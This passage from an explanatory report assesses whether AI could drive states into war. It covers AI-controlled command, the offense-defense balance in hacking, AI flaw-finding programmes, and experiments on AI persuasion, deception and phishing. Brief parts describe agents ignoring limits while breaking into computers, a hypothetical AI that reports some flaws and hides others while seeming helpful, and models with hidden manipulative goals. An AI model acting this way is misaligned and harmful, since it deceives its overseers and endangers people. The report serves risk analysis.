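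The danger increases well before that point, because it depends on how few positions control a decisive share of the force. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting any one commander and needs five who decide independently, the chance of getting all five is 1 in 100,000. If a single AI system that is just as easy to corrupt replaces them, the chance is 1 in 10. Five AI systems running the same model would be little safer than one, since a trick that worked on the first would probably work on the others.

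Nuclear states have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a few people control enormous force. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from their experience:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders, thanks to authentication and well-defended communications.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one position can control, and avoids giving every part the same weakness.
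- **Soundness of command** is a check on the orders themselves, for example by requiring more than one party to approve them or by having systems further down refuse illegal ones.

He expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. That resistance would weaken the defense against an AI that tries to start a war by deception. If an AI convinced a commander that an attack was under way, the commander's order to respond would be genuine and would pass authentication. Only a check on the order itself could stop it, and commanders have the least reason to want that safeguard.

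The argument depends on AI systems being more obedient than soldiers. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were not obviously obedient, but they ignored limits rather than questioning orders, so their disobedience was no safeguard. Developers could perhaps train military systems to refuse illegal orders, as Torges suggests, but this would help only if the refusals were reliable and an intruder could not switch them off.

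How far automation will go is also uncertain. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke noted in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that most military uses of AI were in unglamorous areas such as logistics and maintenance, and they expected technical problems and slow procurement to delay other uses. AI has improved a lot since then, and Torges thinks competition could overcome such delays, because a country whose rival automates may feel forced to do the same. No state is known to have built the fully automated army under a single commander that he forecasts.

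## Whether defenders with AI can keep pace with attackers

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's skill relative to the defences at the time. American auditors tested weapons with the defences they had then, but a future AI attacker would face newer ones, and defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. A hacker able to break into any computer of 2026 might fail against one that an equally capable AI had spent a year repairing. Even a mediocre hacker, however, can get into a portal that nobody has checked.

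The offence-defence balance is strategists' term for how hard it is to attack compared with defending, given equal resources. It is often measured as a ratio of spending, so if an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. That ratio favours the defender, but an attacker with ten times the defender's resources would still win. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that no single balance covers all cyberattacks, because it depends on who is attacking whom and for what purpose. For example, stealing a hospital's files may be easy even if forging a military order is nearly impossible.

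### A program with a hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly argue that the balance between attack and defense can shift as both sides invest more, even if they always invest equally. In their analogy, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because invaders can walk around the shorter wall.

In their model of hacking, attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws. A flaw that only the attackers find gives them a zero-day. If both sides find it, the defenders repair it and the attackers can't use it. If the program has N flaws, and the attackers find A of them and the defenders find D, the attackers can expect A × (N − D) / N zero-days.

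When both sides search for more software flaws, this helps the attackers at first and the defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random. The defenders have missed 90 per cent of the flaws, so about 9 of the attackers' 10 are zero-days, flaws the defenders don't know about. If each side finds 50, the attackers can expect 25 zero-days. If each finds 90, the attackers can expect 9, and if each finds all 100, they have none.

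The attackers gain at first because two random searches of a large program rarely turn up the same flaws. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005 that defensive searching does little good for this reason, and the model agrees with him as long as both sides find only a few. But the two sides' finds may overlap much more than random searches would, for example if both find the easiest flaws first:

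| Defenders find | Attackers find | Zero-days if finds are random | Zero-days if both find the easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | 45 | 40 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, the attackers' zero-days are the flaws that attackers have the skill to find and defenders don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that the flaws found by different automated tools might overlap more than those found by different human experts, which would favour defenders.

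In the model, attackers can have very few zero-days and still be likely to have at least one. Suppose each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws at random. The attackers then have slightly less than one zero-day on average, but a 99 per cent chance of having found the one flaw the defenders missed. If a single flaw is enough to get in, the defenders gain very little until they have found almost all of them. They do better if attackers need several flaws in a row, as is usual against a well-protected system.

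The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that defenders instantly fix every flaw they find, but neither was true in 2026.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with defenders through Project Glasswing, a programme that began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the first members. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, offers approved defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work.

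Both programmes have found large numbers of flaws. In October, Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

The Firefox browser shows how well defenders can do with AI. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code and can change it without asking anyone.

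Much of the world's software has no such staff. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and companies build them into their own products. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its own search of such programs, separate from its partners' work. On 2 November it showed:

- 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found
- 5,087 that Anthropic or its contractors had reported to the people who maintain the software
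- 629 that those people had fixed, as far as Anthropic knew

Anthropic had reported only about one in eight of the possible flaws, because people have to check most of them first. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws.

In May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update attributed the low number to how recent most reports were. That explanation is now less convincing. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds by 22 May. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those flaws, about 60 per cent of them still had no known fix more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably wrong or trivial, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without announcing it.

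VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, compares the 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list with all 37,966 possible flaws and calls the result a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who had never heard of most of those flaws. VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Outside security firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but the developers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports and had confirmed only six, all of low severity. Those reports came from a newer service that leaves more checking to maintainers.

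VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that attackers had easier ways to break in.

OpenAI reports far more fixes than Anthropic, but the two companies' figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says that by June, people had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and software had judged another 500,000 or so fixed automatically. Codex Security's users are often repairing their own code, while Anthropic's dashboard tracks reports that strangers send to volunteers. Anthropic's customers also worked quickly on their own code, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

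### Why fixes take so long

Somebody has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, work out how serious it is, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and release it. Then everyone who uses the program has to install the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster than these steps. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with its reports.

The delay in repairing flaws can undo most of the benefit of finding them. In the invented program, when attackers and defenders each found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attackers had 9 zero-days left. If the defenders have repaired only one in eight of the flaws they found, about 80 of the attackers' 90 still work. Many of these are no longer strictly zero-days, because someone who could fix them knows about them, but attackers can still use them. Publishing a repair can also make things worse for people who don't install it,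 because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

AI can also write patches. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that validated and patched 948 flaws in the core of Linux for $1.2 million in computing, or about $1,270 each. These are probably the same 948 flaws for which GPT-6 Cyber built exploits. OpenAI says the Linux maintainers are moving quickly, but they still have to review the patches, and The Hacker News cites findings that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. Skilled engineers can speed up the process by bringing maintainers finished patches instead of bug reports, as they did in a project that OpenAI set up with the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 accepted patches at the outset. Serious flaws can still take a long time to fix. OpenAI's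 *Patch the Planet* update describes two months of coordinated work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites.

Weapons and industrial equipment take even longer to fix. A weapon may need months of testing. A power station may run for a year or more between planned shutdowns, and its operators are reluctant to change anything in the meantime. Some machines outlast the company that wrote their software, so nobody is left to write the fix. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry each update in by hand, which is probably much the same way Stuxnet entered Iran's plant. None of the fix counts above covers weapons, but armed forces are unlikely to fix flaws faster than Mozilla does.

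### Software that comes with a proof

Instead of searching for flaws one at a time, defenders can sometimes prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, so that no attacker, however clever, can find one. They write an exact description of what the program should do and a mathematical proof that the code always does it, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished the main proof, which showed that the code matched its specification. Later proofs showed that seL4 could keep programs apart, so that a hacked program could not interfere with the others.

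The US defence research agency DARPA tried this approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) project, which began in 2012. At the start, a red team (experts hired to attack the system) easily took over an ordinary small drone. Engineers then rebuilt the drone's important software using seL4 and other methods that rule out common flaws. The red team had six weeks to attack the new version, with access to its source code, and failed to take control.

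DARPA's engineers also put seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. This time they gave the red team control of the part of the onboard computer that handled the camera. The attackers could do as they liked there but could not reach the systems that flew the helicopter. This is impressive because most attackers have to work to get the access this team was given. Such protection would matter most if an AI got into a weapon through some minor component.

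But those attackers were human and had a few weeks, and a superintelligence would look for whatever the proof left out. seL4's proof assumes that the processor works as described. In 2018, researchers revealed that many common processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, a kind of leak the proof did not cover.

The description can also be wrong or incomplete. Cryptographers had proved part of the Wi-Fi security system secure before researchers found a way around it in 2017. The proofs were correct, but they left out something that real devices did. A proof about a helicopter's software also can't stop an authorised officer who has been lied to from sending the helicopter to the wrong place.

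The other obstacle has been the labor required. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. Linux has more than 30 million lines, so at the same rate a proof would take some 60,000 person-years, if anyone could prove it correct in its present form. AI may reduce this labor a lot, because a computer can check each proof it attempts and reject the bad ones. Armed forces would still have to replace the old software on each machine with proven software.

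### A stronger attacker or many weaker defenders

The argument that a much stronger AI would outpace defenders is strongest if the AI keeps its advantage secret. In April, Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major browser and operating system, and defenders fixed many of them over the following months. In later tests by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra still found more, but it was working for people who could report them. An AI pursuing its own plans would have no reason to disclose the flaws it found, and defenders might not learn how capable it was until it attacked.

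Giving defenders early access to a model wouldn't help much if the model itself were the attacker. Glasswing and Daybreak let defenders use a model before most criminals can, though Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* warns that other developers may release similar models without safeguards. But a model that attacks on its own would have had its abilities since its developer trained it, before any defender could use them. It might even be the tool that defenders rely on to find flaws, in which case it could, for example, report 90 flaws, hide another 10, and still seem very helpful.

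A second model from a different developer could expose that by finding some of the missing 10. This is part of the case for using many weaker AIs. Suppose ten models each find a random 20 of the 100 flaws. Together they will find about 89. If they all find the same 20, the other nine add nothing. Defenders therefore need models that differ from one another, though some flaws may still be too subtle for any of them.

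Defenders also have an easier job in one respect, because they can repair a flaw without working out how to exploit it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's clearest advantage over earlier models was in building exploits rather than finding flaws. If that pattern holds, defenders using a weaker model can find and fix many of the flaws that a stronger model could exploit. Defenders also usually have the source code, and they can search a program for flaws before anyone else has a copy.

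Some people also find history reassuring. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) points to death rates in war, which show no obvious long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. This seems right, because if attacking became much easier, countries might surrender sooner or take more care to avoid war, and deaths could stay the same or fall. History also contains no case of an attacker far more intelligent than everyone defending against it.

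A large number of weaker defenders should be most effective at protecting public software like Linux, because thousands of people can examine it with whatever models they have. Few people are allowed to see a missile system's code, and they can use only the models their government permits on secret networks. Secrecy also hinders the attacker, which may have no copy of the code to search, but a single theft would remove that protection without giving the defenders any more help.

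## What experiments show about AI persuading and deceiving people

Better software can't stop an official from believing a lie. Whether an AI could deceive people into war depends on how well it can influence them, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of volunteers. Most of these experiments measure whether an AI can change opinions. To start a war, it might instead have to impersonate a trusted person or get people to act against their own interests.

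Evidence of one of these abilities is only weak evidence of the others. People risk nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about housing policy, but someone who stands to lose money or a career by agreeing has a reason to think again. Impersonation may not involve any persuasion. A commander may follow an order because it seems to come from the defence minister, so the outcome depends on how good the imitation is and whether the commander checks who sent it.

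### Changing opinions

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. Without that information, its lead over human debaters was small enough to be due to chance.

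*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinions by about 9 points on average. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

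Personal information added less than half a point this time. Facts, or at least statements that sounded like facts, mattered much more. Models told to concentrate on information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

AI has an obvious advantage over people at that task, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured it in their 2026 contest between AI and human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten issues and could win up to £1,000.

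| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but didn't produce a statistically significant improvement. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was reliably better than the average AI.

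The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much material it can give a willing reader. That advantage might be much smaller with a minister who reads one-page summaries or takes five-minute phone calls.

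The research is more mixed than these results suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools earlier studies, notes that some found AI at least as persuasive as people, while others found it less persuasive. It attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context.

### Persuading people of things that are false

An AI trying to start a war would probably have to convince somebody of something untrue. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people and paid the quiz takers for correct answers. A persuader, either a human or an AI, argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money if they succeeded.

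People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. This fell to 62 per cent when a paid human argued for the wrong answers, and to 55 per cent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, did so. Claude lowered scores by about twice as much as the humans did, but quiz takers still got most of the questions right, including the ones on which Claude was trying to mislead them.

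Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each further question. Quiz takers who had clearly seen through one of Claude's false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards (61 per cent of the time, down from 73). There was no such drop for human persuaders. An AI that advised an official every day might therefore have to lie only when it mattered most.

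In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Arguing against the theories was not clearly more effective on average, although it produced more very large changes in belief. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and almost as effectively.

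Other results are more encouraging. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, its ability to increase belief in conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards would not help much against an AI that ignored its instructions, but rebutting its claims might. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, belief ended up nearly 6 points lower than before the experiment. An adviser who corrected a misled minister could have a similar effect. But the rebuttal in the experiment came straight away and covered every false claim, and an adviser in a crisis may not know which claims are false.

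In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI models and human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people felt that the persuader had lied. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the most persuasive set-ups got nearly 30 per cent wrong. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the results don't mean that lying works better than telling the truth. Models that produce more claims may simply get more of them wrong.

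### How long it lasts, and whether it works in ordinary use

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later contest, conversations with AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, but the effect was only 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Fading over months would matter in an election campaign, but it would offer little protection in a crisis that might be over in a week.

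All these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using AI for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

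The secret campaign moved opinions by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open argument with a chatbot, which another group had at the end, moved them by 0.49. One reason for the gap is that 40 per cent of the people in the secret campaign never saw a mention of the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. Another seems to be that brief remarks in passing don't change many minds. Even if the entire effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would be only about 0.08 points for them, a sixth of the effect of one open argument.

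This is good evidence against the idea that a popular chatbot could quietly talk a country into a war, but weaker evidence about an official who asks an AI for advice. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly told it to give some of them a favourable view of social media. That moved opinions about five times as much as the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A minister who asks an AI what a rival's troop movements mean has raised the subject himself, so his position is more like that of the paid users.

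### Getting people to act

Persuading people to act is a different task from changing their minds, not just a harder one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 people, in which AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Signing required a real name and email address.

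The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two abilities may still be related. A second experiment with eight methods found no clear relationship either, and the method that relied on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures.

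Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If the same is true of leaders, an AI could more easily get a president who already favours a strike to order one than change the mind of a president who opposes it.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. It increased the average gift by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

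Petitions and small gifts don't show whether an AI can get people to act against their own interests. The quiz takers who believed Claude's false arguments did lose money, but only a little. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions closer to the ones people worry about. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. Others read cards that argued for one side.

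The results varied by topic. Compared with the cards, the AI made people more willing to put a small bonus into their chosen investments and to sign a petition, but it had no clear effect on whether they would give up money for a supplement. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so a finding about British volunteers may not apply to Indian or Pakistani volunteers, and is even less likely to apply to Indian or Pakistani generals.

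Some copies of the model were explicitly told to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear. In the policy conversations, 30 per cent of their replies used such methods, compared with 9 per cent for copies that had only the hidden goal. Yet the more manipulative copies were not significantly better at changing people's views on policy or getting them to act. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 233 people. An AI with a hidden objective influenced their financial and emotional decisions about as well without a set of established psychological tactics as with them.

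Experiments can't go much further, because researchers aren't allowed to persuade volunteers to seriously harm themselves. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests may therefore stay untested until criminals use AI this way.

### Impersonating people

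Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on a link. Of those who got an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI wrote and sent without help. In similar studies a year earlier, AI had needed human help to match the experts.

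Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 73 per cent. The volunteers had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them less suspicious than usual. Clicking a link takes a second and seems harmless, unlike ordering an attack, so the experiment is better evidence about how an intruder might get into an office network than about how one might start a war.

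Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 deceptive emails and raised no false alarms about 18 genuine ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show how often such a filter would hold back a real message, and holding one back in a crisis could be a serious mistake.

In July 2025, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The department thought the impostor was probably trying to get information or access to accounts. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

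The case shows that even a clumsy impostor can get a message to a foreign minister, which is part of the access step in the war scenario. It doesn't show that a minister would believe the message, let alone act on it. But the public heard about this impostor because somebody noticed. A successful one would be less likely to make the news, so known cases probably make impersonation look less effective than it is.

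### From volunteers to officials

No published experiment has tried to deceive a head of government about an attack, so any conclusion about officials involves a lot of guesswork. A volunteer who discusses rail fares with a chatbot has no reason to suspect a lie or check what it says. Officials should be harder to deceive, because they know that foreign governments lie to them, and they can consult advisers and intelligence agencies or telephone the person who supposedly sent a message.

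Officials also work with people they have trusted for years. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest were all strangers to their listeners, and the researchers warn that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listeners already trust.

Time pressure has the opposite effect, because a leader who thinks missiles will land in ten minutes may not have time to check. An official might also believe a false report for an hour even if nobody could change his mind about taxation.

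The best evidence about military people comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, some of it wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. Their results were compared with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

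When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets followed the bad advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences in skill at the task and knowledge of AI. Both groups ignored good advice from the AI much more often than they followed bad advice. These results are somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that soldiers will do whatever a computer tells them.

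But the cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded anything, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. The wrong advice was also random, whereas a deceiver would choose the moment and make the false answer plausible. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively. That is sensible, but it means an AI with an excellent record would be better placed to mislead them than an unreliable one. An 8 per cent error rate could also be far too high if many officers had to decide whether to shoot down an airliner.

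### Whether small effects rule out superpersuasion

Some people fear "superpersuasion", an ability to get almost anybody to believe or do almost anything. None of the experiments has found it. The models typically moved opinions by 9 to 14 points out of 100, most of the change disappeared within months, and eight weeks of secret influence had almost no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication in which psychology sets hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. If those theories are right, a much more intelligent AI might not be much more persuasive.

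However, a modest average can hide large changes in some people's views. In the contest with human experts, 48 per cent of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. The debaters had picked these policies because they expected to argue well for them, so 48 per cent is probably higher than it would be for an average policy, though it is still remarkable for a conversation of a quarter of an hour.

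Those who take superpersuasion seriously also point out that an AI might need only one well-placed person. In the first of the conspiracy experiments, belief moved by at least 40 points in 7 per cent of the people the AI tried to mislead. The risk this implies depends on how many people the AI could choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that 7 per cent of officials are that easy to mislead. If any one of ten officials could set off a crisis, the chance that at least one is susceptible is about 52 per cent. If three particular officials all have to be fooled separately, it is about 0.03 per cent. The argument is therefore strong where a single official can act alone but weak where several have to agree, unless the same false report could fool them all.

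Later models could be more persuasive than today's, and none of these experiments used GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that did so well at hacking. But AI is improving much more slowly at persuasion than at hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a thousand times as much would add about 5 points, enough to help a political campaign but not to control people's minds. Better training methods could add more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size differed by 3.5 points.

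Every experiment so far has tested fairly short text conversations or passing remarks about subjects that most volunteers didn't care deeply about. A superintelligence might use the same methods slightly better, or it might find methods nobody has tried. The results make the first look more likely than it did a few years ago, but they can't rule out the second.

The war scenario also doesn't require superhuman persuasion. Fraudsters of ordinary intelligence convince people to hand over their life savings, which no experiment would be allowed to attempt. An AI only as good as the best human liars could be dangerous if it reached the right official when its lie was already plausible.

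## Cases in which false information pushed states toward conflict

Researchers can't test whether a lie would bring a real government close to war, but governments have acted on false information many times. The best-known cases include machine errors, hoaxes and, in 2026, a mistake by an AI chatbot. None involved an AI trying to deceive anyone, but they still help in judging whether an AI could manipulate people into war, because an official who believes a false report may react in much the same way whatever its source.

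### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

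The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's commando forces. The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified what the ship was carrying. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) explains that the analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for military intelligence. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that military decision-makers are used to relying on documents in that format.

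Officials did not look closely at the report until just before the planned operation. They then discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's text credits officials.) By then the analyst, everyone who passed the report on and the people who planned the interception had missed the error.

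CNN's account relies on anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. The extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) cites four people for the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, and two sources said military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

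Officials neither confirmed nor denied any of this. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately reply when asked about it (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). A defence official later told the Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). Three Democratic senators asked inspectors general to investigate, but the material they released did not independently establish what had happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

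Boarding the ship would have been dangerous but might well not have led to war. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships followed it, and it was stuck at sea for about three weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because in 1993 China had a much weaker navy and agreed to the search, while in 2026 American forces were preparing an armed boarding in the middle of a war.

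The case shows how far a false report can get through a modern military before anyone checks it. It does not show that an AI could plant one on purpose, and nobody has suggested that the chatbot, the analyst or a foreign government was trying to mislead the US military.

### Two false missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

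The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the nuclear bomber and missile forces. This did not confirm it, because all those screens got their data from NORAD's computers. When officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, they found no sign of missiles, and within minutes they decided the alarm was false.

This is probably the closest a machine error has come to a deliberate forgery. People who knew what a Soviet attack should look like had written the exercise data, and it looked real on the screens. The false warning was exposed because the data had no effect on the sensors themselves.

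On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning satellite reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered as the flames of rocket engines.

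Petrov decided without proof that the alarm was false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The radar evidence was weak, because the radars could not have detected missiles that early in their flight. He later said he had thought the chances that the alarm was real were about even. His decision was harder because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with the United States were very poor.

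Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but he would not have been the one to order a launch. His superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and several minutes later the radars would have detected no missiles. Nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted, because the warning went no further than him.

### Deliberate lies

A hoax phone call came closer to what the war claim describes. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from a Pakistani militant group were still fighting in Mumbai, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about 24 hours, with armed aircraft in the air.

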